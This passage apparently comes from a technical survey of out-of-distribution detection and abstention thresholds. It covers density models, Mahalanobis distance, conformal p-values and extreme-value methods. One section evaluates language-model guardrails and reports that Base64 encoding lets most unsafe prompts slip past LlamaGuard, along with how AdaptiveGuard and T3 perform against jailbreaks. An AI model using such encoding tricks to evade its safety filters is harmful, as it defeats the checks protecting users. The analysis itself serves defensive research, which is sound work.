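L(x) is the classifier's expected loss at x, w is the weight of the penalty, and Z is a constant that makes the idealized distribution add up to one. The ratio falls steadily as the expected loss rises, so setting a threshold on the ratio is equivalent to setting one on the expected loss. Soen and colleagues recover Chow's rule when the classifier is optimal and the settings are suitable.

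Their region therefore has the same weakness. In the one-dimensional example, with L(x) as the probability of error and w set to 1, the ratio is 0.62 at x = 0 and 1.02 at x = 9. As its threshold rises, a system that abstains on low ratios would abstain on the ambiguous input at x = 0 long before the novel one at x = 9. The definition also applies only where the real data distribution has nonzero probability, so it gives no principled answer for inputs that fall elsewhere.

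Soen and colleagues estimate L(x) from the classifier's own probabilities, after calibrating them with temperature scaling. If a network is wrongly confident about an unfamiliar input, the estimated loss is close to zero and the system accepts the input. The method works with an already trained classifier, and an operator can change the abstain rate by moving one threshold. On three datasets of sensor readings and handwritten digits, it matched or beat four methods that learn when to abstain, though some of those became more competitive when the training labels were noisy. These experiments tested ambiguity abstention, so they provide no evidence about OOD inputs.

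### When abstentions do not have a constant price

Chow's rule, the combined rule and Kalai and Kanade's guarantee all assign the same penalty to each additional abstention of a given kind, so the system can decide about each input separately. This assumption fails when reviewers have limited time, because the penalty for one more abstention then depends on how many cases they already have.

Suppose the system receives only the 98,000 ID inputs from the one-dimensional example in a day, and the first 5,000 reviews cost 0.1 each, while any beyond that cost 0.3 because they require overtime. With c = 0.1, the system would abstain on about 6,670 inputs, so some reviews would cost 0.3. With c = 0.3, it would abstain on about 2,290 and leave some of the 0.1 reviews unused. The best choice is to abstain on exactly the 5,000 inputs with the highest error probabilities, which puts the boundary at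 an error probability of about 15%. The operator can reach that boundary by capping abstentions at 5,000, but not by setting c to either review cost. More generally, the right value of c is the cost of the last review, which depends on the workload, so the operator has to work out the threshold and the workload together. On a day with half as much traffic, every review would cost 0.1, and the boundary should move back to 10% even though the classifier and the mix of inputs are the same.

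## Benchmark experiments: how well density models pick out unfamiliar inputs

The best abstain region depends on the ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x), but a developer who has only ID data can estimate only p_in. Bishop proposed in 1994 to use this estimate alone and distrust any input with a low density. Researchers test this idea by training a density model on one dataset and checking whether inputs from another dataset get lower densities. In tests of the strongest image models of 2018, unfamiliar images often got higher densities than familiar ones.

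### Higher densities for unfamiliar images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs, and a second copy on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns an image x into a vector z = f(x) whose values should follow a standard Gaussian distribution. This gives an exact density for every image:

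log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is high when z lies near the centre of the Gaussian. The second, called the volume term, measures how much the network stretches the space around x.

The table gives the average result in bits per dimension, the negative log density divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a higher density.

| Training data | Test images | Bits per dimension |
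|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. A classifier that abstained on the lowest-density images would reject photographs of frogs and trucks and label most of the house-number images.

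The whole distribution of SVHN densities was shifted upwards, so a few odd images did not cause this. Glow also gave SVHN images higher densities after training on celebrity faces or on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. Two other kinds of density model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders (VAEs), had the same problem, and stopping the training early did not help. The effect runs in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on SVHN house numbers does not give higher densities to CIFAR-10 photographs.

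When Nalisnick and colleagues split the density into its two terms, the Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers, as hoped, but the volume term was higher by a larger amount. They then trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, and it still assigned higher density to the house numbers. For this simpler version, they could explain the gap using the mean and variance of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's log-density.

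### Density depends on the coordinates

The volume term reflects a general property of densities. If an engineer re-encodes the data with an invertible function f, the density at each point changes to

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

so it falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f pushes them together. The last section gave the example of replacing a measurement by its logarithm. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove how far this can go. They start from a principle that with unlimited data, the decision whether an input is anomalous should not depend on how somebody encoded it. Density thresholds violate the principle even if the density model is exact.

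Their first construction makes all inputs equally dense. In the one-dimensional example with classes centred on −2 and 2, let f map each x to the share of ID inputs below it. The ordinary input x = 2 maps to 0.75, and the novel input x = 9 maps to within a trillionth of 1. Their densities change from 0.20 and about 5 × 10⁻¹² to exactly 1 for both, so no density threshold can separate them, even though f is invertible and loses no information. A second construction can give each point any chosen density by changing a single coordinate, so it can even reverse the density ranking.

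Le Lan and Dinh would accept that nobody encodes images this way and that pixels or network features are sensible choices. Their theorem leaves open whether density works in a particular encoding. They argue that the choice of encoding contains the assumptions that make detection work, and that developers should state those assumptions. A density ratio does not depend on the encoding, as the last section explained.

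### In high dimensions the densest point is atypical

A standard Gaussian distribution with 1,000 independent coordinates has its highest density at the mean, where every coordinate is zero. A sample's squared distance from the mean is a sum of 1,000 squared values that average 1 each, so samples lie about √1000, or 31.6, units away, and nearly all lie between 29.5 and 33.7. The density at the mean is e⁵⁰⁰ times the density at a typical sample, but the region near the mean is so small that practically no sample falls there.

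Suppose OOD inputs come from a Gaussian with the same mean and half the standard deviation. They lie about 16 units from the mean, where the density is e³⁷⁵ times that of a typical familiar input. A system that abstains on low-density inputs would accept all of them.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that image models can assign high density to images they never generate. Of all the inputs tested on their FashionMNIST model, an entirely black image had the highest density, but the model never generates black images. Similarly, a model trained on CIFAR-10 doesn't generate anything that looks like a house number.

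Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) dispute this explanation in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They consider errors in the fitted models a more plausible cause, because a correct density for photographs of animals and vehicles should be close to zero on house numbers. They also prove that no detector can guarantee results better than chance without assumptions about which OOD distributions matter. Guarantees fail because an OOD source could produce inputs only from the region a detector accepts, and the detector would miss all of them.

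### Likelihood ratios

One repair brings back a ratio by supplying a stand-in for p_out. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train one density model on the ordinary images and a second, "background" model on copies with random changes to the pixels. The score for a new image is

log p(x) − log p_background(x)

and the system treats low values as unfamiliar. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains the method by splitting an image into a background part and a foreground part with independent densities. The random changes damage the foreground more than the background. If both models learn the background equally well, the background terms cancel, and only the foreground affects the score.

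This fits the failure on clothing and digits, where background pixels dominate the density. Ren and colleagues measured the improvement by AUROC, the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With FashionMNIST as the familiar data and MNIST as the unfamiliar data, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.091 for the plain density to 0.996. The clothing images with the lowest ratios had rare patterns, so among familiar images, a system would abstain on these first.

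The result does not carry over to every model and dataset. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares several scores on a VAE trained on FashionMNIST. Two of the alternatives to the likelihood ratio are a correction for how complex an image is and a training method that regularizes the model by image frequency, or how finely the brightness varies. The figures are AUROC values:

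| Unfamiliar images | Plain density | Likelihood ratio | Complexity correction | Frequency regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 | 0.909 |
| SVHN | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.929 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 | 1.000 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 | 1.000 |

The likelihood ratio fixes the MNIST failure but detects house numbers at close to chance, while the plain density detected them almost perfectly. Decision theory suggests this happens because the background model amounts to a guess about p_out. It assumes that unfamiliar images look like disturbed versions of familiar ones, so the ratio can do badly when the real OOD inputs look different. An operator who tested the likelihood ratio only on MNIST would miss the drop in performance on house numbers.

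### Typicality tests

Instead of asking whether a density is low, Nalisnick and colleagues check whether it is unusual in either direction. Their test has four steps:

1. Compute −log p(x) for the training inputs and take the average, which estimates the model's entropy.
2. Draw many random batches of M inputs from held-out ID data, and record how far each batch's average lies from the entropy estimate.
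3. Set the threshold at a high quantile of these gaps. They used the 99% quantile.
4. Flag a new batch if its average lies further from the entropy estimate than the threshold.

In the 1,000-dimensional example with single inputs (M = 1), familiar inputs vary by about 22 around the average value of −log p, while the OOD inputs with half the standard deviation fall 375 below it, so the test flags all of them. The test also detected unfamiliar images in several of the cases where density alone had failed, but results for the same pair of datasets varied greatly with the kind of density model.

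Since the test uses only the density, it cannot detect an unfamiliar input whose density is ordinary. In the Gaussian example, the point with 31.6 in its first coordinate and zeros everywhere else passes with an almost perfect score, although a first coordinate of 31.6 would practically never occur. The test also fails under Le Lan and Dinh's first construction, which re-encodes the inputs so that they all have the average density and therefore all pass.

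Larger batches make the test more sensitive because random variation averages out, but most classifiers have to decide on one input at a time. If a system flags a batch of 50 scans because 10 are unfamiliar, it must either abstain on the 40 familiar scans too or find the 10 unfamiliar ones.

### Mahalanobis distance in a network's features

Density models can also work on a classifier's internal representation, which has far fewer dimensions than the image and leaves out much of the background. The simplest version fits one Gaussian to each class. A developer runs the training inputs through the network, computes the mean representation μ_c of each class c, and computes one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together. For a new input with representation z, the Mahalanobis distance to class c is

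d_c(x) = √((z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c))

and the OOD score is the smallest of these distances. Half the squared distance equals −log p(z) for that class's Gaussian, apart from a constant, so this is a density threshold in another form.

A two-dimensional example shows what the covariance matrix contributes. Let class A have its mean at (0, 0) and class B at (0, 6). Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together. For an input that differs from a class mean by (a, b), the formula becomes

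d² = (a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.36

| Input | Ordinary distance to A | Mahalanobis distance to A | Mahalanobis distance to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.11 | 9.54 |
| (2, −2) | 2.83 | 6.32 | 16.1 |

Both inputs are the same straight-line distance from class A, but (2, 2) lies along the direction in which members of the class vary most. About 11% of members lie further out than (2, 2), while only about two in a billion lie as far out as (2, −2). A threshold of 2.45, which accepts 95% of a two-dimensional Gaussian class, therefore accepts (2, 2) and flags (2, −2).

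The same correction can help with real text. In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) compared 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts by how far their representations lay from the average safe text. Ordinary distance had an AUROC of 0.733, and Mahalanobis distance had 0.944. But on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests to language models, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.272. Most of the harmful requests lay closer to the centre of the safe data than ordinary safe prompts did, which is the same kind of failure as Glow's with house numbers.

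### Densities from latent diffusion models

A Gaussian for each class is a crude description of a network's features. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether a much better density model of those features would be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They trained a diffusion model on the features that image classifiers from the OpenOOD benchmark produced for their training images. A diffusion model adds noise to its training data in small steps and learns to predict the noise so it can remove it.

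They computed three scores from it:

- For the exact density, they follow a representation along a smooth path to a point in a Gaussian distribution. The density at that point plus the accumulated change in volume gives the density at the start, much as in Glow.
- For the endpoint density, they leave out the change in volume.
- For the diffusion-loss score, they measure how well the model predicts added noise when told to assume each of the classifier's five most likely labels, and check whether one label clearly fits best.

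In this setting, the 2018 failure largely disappeared. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC was 0.933 for the exact density and 0.939 for the endpoint density.

The benchmark divides unfamiliar images into near OOD, which resemble the training data, and far OOD, which do not. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are two other collections of object photographs, and the far sets include digits, house numbers and textures. Järve and colleagues compared their scores with six leading detectors that use the same networks. These are the FPR95 figures in percent, and lower is better:

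| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, near | ImageNet-200, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the six existing detectors | 34.0 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 24.3 | 50.7 | 27.2 |
| Exact density | 58.4 | 62.5 | 93.1 | 34.0 | 53.8 | 87.4 |
| Endpoint density | 40.2 | 64.5 | 90.7 | 26.8 | 56.6 | 82.7 |
| Diffusion-loss score | 50.9 | 55.8 | 56.6 | 36.0 | 60.1 | 41.5 |

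The first row overstates how well any single existing method performs, because it takes the best result in each column, and the six results come from four different detectors. An operator has to choose one detector in advance. On CIFAR-10 the best detector is a nearest-neighbour method, which measures the distance to stored training examples and needs no density model.

The latent densities were competitive on the two CIFAR datasets but almost useless on ImageNet-200, which has 200 classes of larger photographs. On ImageNet-200, a single Gaussian detected near-OOD images better (AUROC 0.709) than the exact density did (0.522). Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for so many classes. On CIFAR-100, the familiar test images had visibly different densities from the training images, which suggests overfitting. A threshold based on the training densities could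 therefore make the classifier abstain more often than the operator planned.

Järve and colleagues do not state which class they treat as positive, and the choice changes what these percentages mean for reviewers. Version 1.5 of OpenOOD treats OOD inputs as positive. If they do too, the system must abstain on 34.0% of familiar images to catch 95% of near-OOD images. With 98,000 familiar and 2,000 OOD inputs a day, reviewers would get about 33,300 familiar images along with 1,900 unfamiliar ones. Under the more common convention, which treats familiar inputs as positive, the system would abstain on 4,900 familiar images and catch 1,320 of the 2,000 unfamiliar ones. So even the best of these detectors would either miss many near-OOD images or send reviewers many familiar ones.

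### A Mahalanobis gate on a language-model guardrail

A guardrail is a program that screens prompts to a language model and blocks unsafe ones. Existing guardrails can miss jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past them. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail, caught 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts but only 12% of the same prompts written in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits.

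Their alternative is a small language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, paired with a Mahalanobis distance test for prompts that resemble neither class. They trained the model on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts in ordinary language, and set the distance threshold at the 99th percentile of the training distances. The evaluation set had 1,050 jailbreaks of ten kinds and 954 ordinary prompts. They flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the flagged prompts were jailbreaks.

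Based on these two figures, it flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. A threshold at the 99th percentile should flag 1%. The threshold came from prompts the network had already trained on, which is a likely reason for the difference.

The test set also contained more jailbreaks than ordinary prompts, a mix few services would see. If jailbreaks made up 1% of traffic and both detection rates stayed the same, only about 22% of flagged prompts would be jailbreaks. AdaptiveGuard retrains itself on whatever the gate flags, so most of its new examples would then be ordinary prompts. In the retraining experiments, Yang and colleagues used only jailbreaks that the gate had correctly identified, so the results do not show how the guardrail would change in that case.

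The gate's network learned to separate ordinary prompts from disguised ones by training on 17,176 jailbreak prompts from another collection, so the gate is not a pure novelty detector either. The experiment shows that a detector can generalize from some jailbreaks to others, which is useful but easier than recognizing an attack without any examples to train on.

### Modelling only safe prompts

Ganguly and colleagues train their system, T3, only on safe prompts. T3 converts each prompt into vectors with three text encoders. For each encoder, it computes four numbers that describe how the prompt lies among its neighbours, such as whether it falls inside the region covered by safe reference prompts. It then fits a density model or a similar one-class method to the safe prompts' twelve numbers, and flags any prompt whose numbers are unusual.

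On OffensEval, a set of offensive posts from Twitter, T3 had a reported AUROC of 0.994. Its reported FPR95 was 2.0%, compared with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a specialized safety classifier. On another hate-speech dataset, the reported FPR95 was 3.5% for T3 and 61.7% for DuoGuard.

Another possible explanation for these scores is that the detectors responded to differences between datasets rather than to harm. The safe test prompts came from the same collections of instructions and questions as the reference prompts, while the harmful ones came from other datasets. A detector could therefore score well just by distinguishing tweets from instructions to a chatbot. Testing it on harmless tweets would show whether it does this, but the benchmark results include no such control. The near-perfect scores on harmful prompts about programming and human resources have the same problem, because the safe prompts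 were general ones.

Two of the experiments do draw safe and harmful examples from the same source. OR-Bench contains safe prompts that language models tend to refuse by mistake, along with toxic ones. Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to 3,500 of the safe prompts and tested it on 1,500 other safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. T3's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.93, depending on the version, and its FPR95 rose to 22% or 25%, compared with 15% for LlamaGuard. On hh-rlhf, which contains pairs of better and worse chatbot responses, every method, including T3, had an AUROC of about 0.5. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the "safe" responses contain profanity and often differ from the others by only a few words. An appendix nevertheless lists hh-rlhf among the sources of T3's safe reference prompts in the main experiments.

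I think the OR-Bench result is the best estimate of how well T3 separates harmful inputs from safe ones. That result is good but much weaker than the headline figures. Much of the gap probably comes from differences between datasets.

The FPR95 figures need a correction too. Ganguly and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when the system catches 95% of harmful ones, but their figures are apparently the share of harmful prompts missed when the system accepts 95% of safe ones. On OR-Bench, the exact figure for one version is 22.17%, which equals 133 of the 600 toxic prompts, and no whole number out of the 1,500 safe prompts gives that percentage. On a set of 46 jailbreaks disguised as students' questions, the figure of 4.35% equals 2 out of 46, and no whole number out of the 250 safe test prompts fits. If this reading is right, the 2.0% on OffensEval means that T3 missed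 2% of the offensive posts while flagging 5% of the safe prompts.

Two of the four neighbourhood numbers also depend on the other prompts in the test batch. To compute them, the method draws a ball around each prompt that reaches its nearest neighbours in the batch, then checks which reference prompts fall inside. If the batch contains thousands of similar hateful posts, each one's ball is small and contains no safe prompts, so the post stands out. A single hateful post among ordinary traffic would have a larger ball, which might well contain safe prompts. In a separate comparison, removing these two numbers raised the FPR95 from about 1–2% to 20–35%. The higher range may be closer to what a service would see if attacks are rare.

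### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores cannot solve these problems. An operator wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. But a confidence threshold tests whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose, and a feature distance tests whether the input produces unusual features. The answers to these three questions often agree, but training a classifier does not guarantee that they will.

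Li and colleagues' clearest example is a network trained to recognize only aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its training doesn't require it to distinguish cats from dogs, so it gives them similar features, and Mahalanobis distance detects dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. To estimate how much error any feature-based method could avoid, they trained a simple classifier directly on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with this advantage over ordinary detectors, it could not fully separate ImageNet from a set of similar photographs of unknown classes. The best existing detectors did worse, largely because most features are irrelevant to detecting any particular kind of unfamiliar image. Choosing the relevant features improved Mahalanobis detection by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best features for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

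Classifiers also give low confidence to familiar images that show several objects. Across 14 ImageNet models, confidence-based scores accepted an average of more than 60% of OOD images when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

Two common remedies only partly solved the problem. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on example outliers improved detection on most benchmarks, but lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of known classes, which it should have labelled. Adding an "unknown" class worked only for unknowns similar to the examples. A network trained on keyboards, porcupines and an "unknown" class of cups and skyscrapers recognized bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters or mice.

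Density models estimate p_in, but Li and colleagues argue that p_in alone gives no information about p_out/p_in. In their one-dimensional example, familiar inputs follow N(0, 1) and unfamiliar ones follow N(2, 1). The correct density model, centred on 0, detects the unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 0.855. A model centred far to the left fits the data very badly, but its AUROC is 0.921 because it gives lower densities to larger values, which is the best possible ranking here. Similarly, with real features, they found that making a Gaussian model fit ImageNet worse steadily improved its detection of OOD images.

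A proof by Järve and colleagues provides the best answer to this, though they did not write it as a reply. If OOD inputs are spread evenly over the representation space, an assumption the last section used to explain plain density thresholds, then a threshold on p_in gives the highest AUROC that any detector can reach. The threshold can also be optimal when the spread is uneven. Suppose the unfamiliar inputs in the example are equally likely to come from N(2, 1) and N(−2, 1). The density ratio then depends only on the distance from 0, and the correct density model is optimal. The badly fitting model does well on the right-hand group, but its AUROC on the left-hand group is 0.079. It did better in the first comparison only because somebody already knew which side the unfamiliar inputs would be on.

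The critique is right that a good density model does not guarantee that unfamiliar inputs will be detected, but a developer who knows nothing about future OOD inputs has a reasonable case for using one. It is still unclear whether a more accurate model helps in practice. On the CIFAR datasets, the diffusion densities in Järve and colleagues' experiment mostly beat simpler density models on the same features. This supports the view that earlier failures came from poor estimates, but the ImageNet results in both papers are evidence against it.

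Li and colleagues also advise developers to decide whether they want to detect a shift or handle it. A hospital may train its classifier to ignore differences between scanners, so that it can label scans from a new machine correctly. The better this works, the harder it is for a detector that uses the classifier's features to distinguish the new scans from the old ones. If the labels are still right, accepting the scans is the best outcome. To check the labels, the hospital needs some scans from the new machine with known diagnoses, because the OOD score measures only how unusual the features are.

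## Statistical guarantees and simulated streams: setting the threshold for deployment

Even a good OOD score needs a threshold, which someone has to choose before the system goes live, usually with plenty of in-distribution (ID) data and few or no OOD examples. ID data can support a guarantee about the ID abstain rate, but limiting the OOD miss rate requires confirmed OOD inputs, most of which arrive only after deployment.

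### Accepting 95% of familiar inputs

Developers usually score familiar inputs held out from training, then set the threshold so that 95% of them pass. Most papers on thresholds use a familiarity score, which is the OOD score with its sign reversed, so the system abstains when the score is low.

This fixes the ID abstain rate at about 5% but does not control the OOD miss rate. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) cites miss rates of 60% to 96% on the original *OpenOOD* benchmark. In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues kept any OOD image from appearing in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets, so newer figures are not directly comparable.

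The current range is much wider. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a classifier that labels 91.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly. These are the OOD miss rates of the best detector for each set of unfamiliar images, with 95% of familiar images accepted:

| Unfamiliar images | OOD miss rate |
|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
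| NINCO (unknown classes, checked image by image) | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard (unknown classes close to the known ones) | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

The last set consists of 655 photographs from ImageNet's validation data that show something outside its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which the original annotators labelled "electric ray". Since these photographs were collected in the same way as those that do show one of the classes, a detector can't rely on a difference in photographic style.

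Rozumnyi and colleagues found no usable method with a miss rate below 51% on this set. The best methods compare each image with the names of the known classes and with thousands of names of similar classes suggested by a language model. When the researchers instead supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the miss rate fell to 6.0%, but an operator seldom knows those names in advance.

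Older networks do worse on ordinary benchmarks. *OODD* (2025) lists an FPR95 of 68.6% on near-OOD images and 38.4% on far-OOD images for ResNet-50 with the energy score, which combines all the logits into one number. The paper defines FPR95 as the OOD miss rate. However, the OpenOOD v1.5 code reverses that convention, so if the experiments used it, the figures are ID abstain rates at a 5% OOD miss rate.

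### What a limit on misses costs

Vishwakarma and colleagues illustrate the choice of threshold with familiarity scores that follow N(4, 1) for ID inputs and N(0, 1) for OOD inputs. A threshold of 2.36 accepts 95% of ID inputs and 0.9% of OOD inputs. An operator who can tolerate accepting 5% of OOD inputs can lower the threshold to 1.64, which reduces the abstain rate on ID inputs from 5% to 0.9%.

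The result changes quickly as the OOD scores move closer. The table keeps the miss rate at 5% and uses the earlier example of 98,000 ID inputs a day:

| OOD scores | Threshold for a 5% miss rate | ID abstain rate | Familiar inputs sent to review each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | 1.64 | 0.9% | 900 |
| N(1, 1) | 2.64 | 8.8% | 8,600 |
| N(2, 1) | 3.64 | 36% | 35,400 |
| N(3, 1) | 4.64 | 74% | 72,600 |

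Because all the curves have the same width, the percentages also give the OOD miss rate under the 95% convention. When OOD scores follow N(3, 1), the operator can abstain on 5% of familiar inputs and miss 74% of OOD inputs, or miss 5% of OOD inputs and abstain on 74% of familiar ones. No threshold keeps both rates low, so the operator needs a score that better separates familiar from OOD inputs.

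Real traffic contains several OOD sources, and the hardest one largely determines the threshold. Suppose the scores of half the OOD inputs follow N(0, 1) and those of the other half follow N(3, 1). Keeping the overall miss rate at 5% requires a threshold of 4.28, which sends 61% of familiar inputs to review and still accepts 10% of the harder OOD inputs.

As Vishwakarma and colleagues point out, OOD examples collected before launch may differ from later ones, so collecting them doesn't solve this problem. If an operator tunes the threshold to miss 5% of OOD inputs with scores distributed as N(0, 1), and the OOD scores then shift to N(3, 1), the miss rate rises to 91%. The ID abstain rate stays at 0.9%, so monitoring ID traffic would not reveal the change.

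### Conformal p-values

A threshold from a finite sample will not give exactly the intended ID abstain rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, work out how far it can be off. They score n held-out ID inputs, the calibration set, and give each new input x the p-value

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score the same as x or lower) / (n + 1)

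If 19 of 999 calibration inputs score at least as low as a new input, the new input's p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02. A system with a 5% target abstains whenever p(x) is at most 0.05. This p-value compares the input with the ID data as a whole, unlike the label-by-label p-values that separate ambiguity from novelty.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new input has the same distribution as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to take any place among the n + 1 scores, so the chance that it lands in the lowest 5% is at most 5%. This holds for any density model, however badly it fits. The guarantee covers only the ID abstain rate, which Bates and colleagues call the false-positive rate. Random scores would also satisfy it, but the classifier would then accept about 95% of OOD inputs.

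The guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, but an operator has only one. For a continuous score, the ID abstain rate from a given calibration set follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where n is the number of calibration inputs and ℓ is (n + 1) times the target, rounded down. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a 5% target, this is Beta(50, 951), which has a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points. About 95% of operators would have an ID abstain rate between 3.7% and 6.4%. At 98,000 ID inputs a day, they would send between 3,600 and 6,300 of them to the review queue. The standard deviation is 2.1 points with 100 calibration inputs and 0.2 points with 10,000.

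The operator keeps the same threshold, so an unlucky draw doesn't average out over time. A system that starts at 6.4% stays there until somebody recalibrates it.

Bates and colleagues therefore build stricter p-values, which hold at every threshold at once for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration inputs, an ordinary p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. The system then abstains less, so it misses more OOD inputs. An operator who needs only one threshold can use the Beta distribution directly. If the operator sets the threshold at the 41st-lowest calibration score instead of the 50th, they can be at least 90% confident that the ID abstain rate is no more than 5%. In the Gaussian example with OOD scores from N(3, 1), this would raise the typical miss rate from 74% to about 77%.

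The calibration set may contain OOD inputs too. The 655 OOD images that Rozumnyi and colleagues found make up 1.3% of ImageNet's validation set, which many developers would calibrate on. These images lower the ID abstain rate only slightly. If the detector flags 35% of them, a threshold set for a 5% rate gives about 4.6%.

#### Limiting wasted reviews

An operator may care more about how many reviews are unnecessary than about the ID abstain rate. Bates and colleagues show that conformal p-values can also control the false discovery rate, the expected share of familiar inputs among those flagged. The method, Benjamini–Hochberg, sorts the p-values of a batch of m inputs from smallest to largest, finds the last one no larger than its rank times α/m, and flags that input and all those before it.

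In a batch of 98,000 familiar and 2,000 OOD inputs, with OOD scores from N(0, 1) and a 10% limit, the method would flag about 1,730 OOD inputs and 190 familiar ones, given enough calibration data. The 95% convention would send reviewers 4,900 familiar inputs and all but about 20 of the OOD ones. The method would therefore give reviewers a shorter queue but miss about 250 more OOD inputs. With OOD scores from N(3, 1), it would flag almost nothing, because too few inputs are unusual enough to keep the queue 90% OOD. It would stay within the limit, but nearly every OOD input would get a label.

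### Extreme-value thresholds

With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1). To abstain on one familiar input in 10,000, an operator therefore needs at least 9,999 calibration inputs, and with that minimum, the single most extreme score would set the threshold. Operators can extrapolate from less data using extreme-value theory, which hydrologists and engineers use to estimate the height of rare floods and waves.

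Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, apply it to distances in a network's representation. For each training example, they measure the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same class. They keep the distances above a cut-off t and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to them. In its standard form, the chance that a distance Z above the cut-off exceeds it by more than z is

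P(Z − t > z | Z > t) = (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the tail fades. The classifier abstains when a new input lies further from its predicted class than a chosen quantile of the fitted distribution. Each class gets its own fit, because one threshold for all classes would reject too many members of a widely spread class and accept too many OOD inputs near a compact one.

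The extrapolation depends on ξ. Suppose 5% of familiar inputs lie beyond the cut-off, σ is 1, and the operator wants the system to abstain on 0.1% of familiar inputs. If the developer assumes ξ is 0, the threshold is 3.9 units past the cut-off. If ξ is really 0.1, the system abstains on 0.18% of familiar inputs, nearly twice the target. A conformal threshold avoids this risk because it assumes nothing about the tail's shape.

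The stated confidence level can also be misleading because the fit covers only distances beyond the cut-off. A 5% tail probability therefore applies only to inputs beyond that point. If 10% of familiar inputs lie beyond the cut-off, the system would abstain on about 0.5% of all familiar inputs. Representations of training examples also tend to be closer together than those of new inputs, so an operator should check the abstain rate on held-out data.

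In tests on ImageNet, Atienza and colleagues' method did slightly worse than a plain nearest-neighbour distance. They define FPR95 as the share of familiar inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On NINCO, FPR95 was 61.0% for their method and 58.9% for nearest neighbours, and on SSB-hard it was 85.3% and 84.1%. But when they kept only a small part of the CIFAR-100 training set, their method's performance changed little, while the nearest-neighbour detector became much worse.

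The "provable" protection in the title is narrow. Atienza and colleagues define an OOD input as one whose distance is extreme relative to the training data, so rejecting extreme distances rejects OOD inputs by definition. Under this definition, a tumour scan whose representation falls among those of the Alzheimer's scans is not OOD, so the classifier would label it. Their theorem concerns adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to change the classifier's label. With a chosen probability, either the classifier abstains on such an input or the alteration is larger than a calculable minimum.

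### Learning the threshold from reviewers

Vishwakarma and colleagues limit the OOD miss rate directly, using the judgments of the experts who handle the abstentions. Their procedure runs on a stream of inputs:

1. At the start, send every input to an expert, who decides whether it is ID or OOD.
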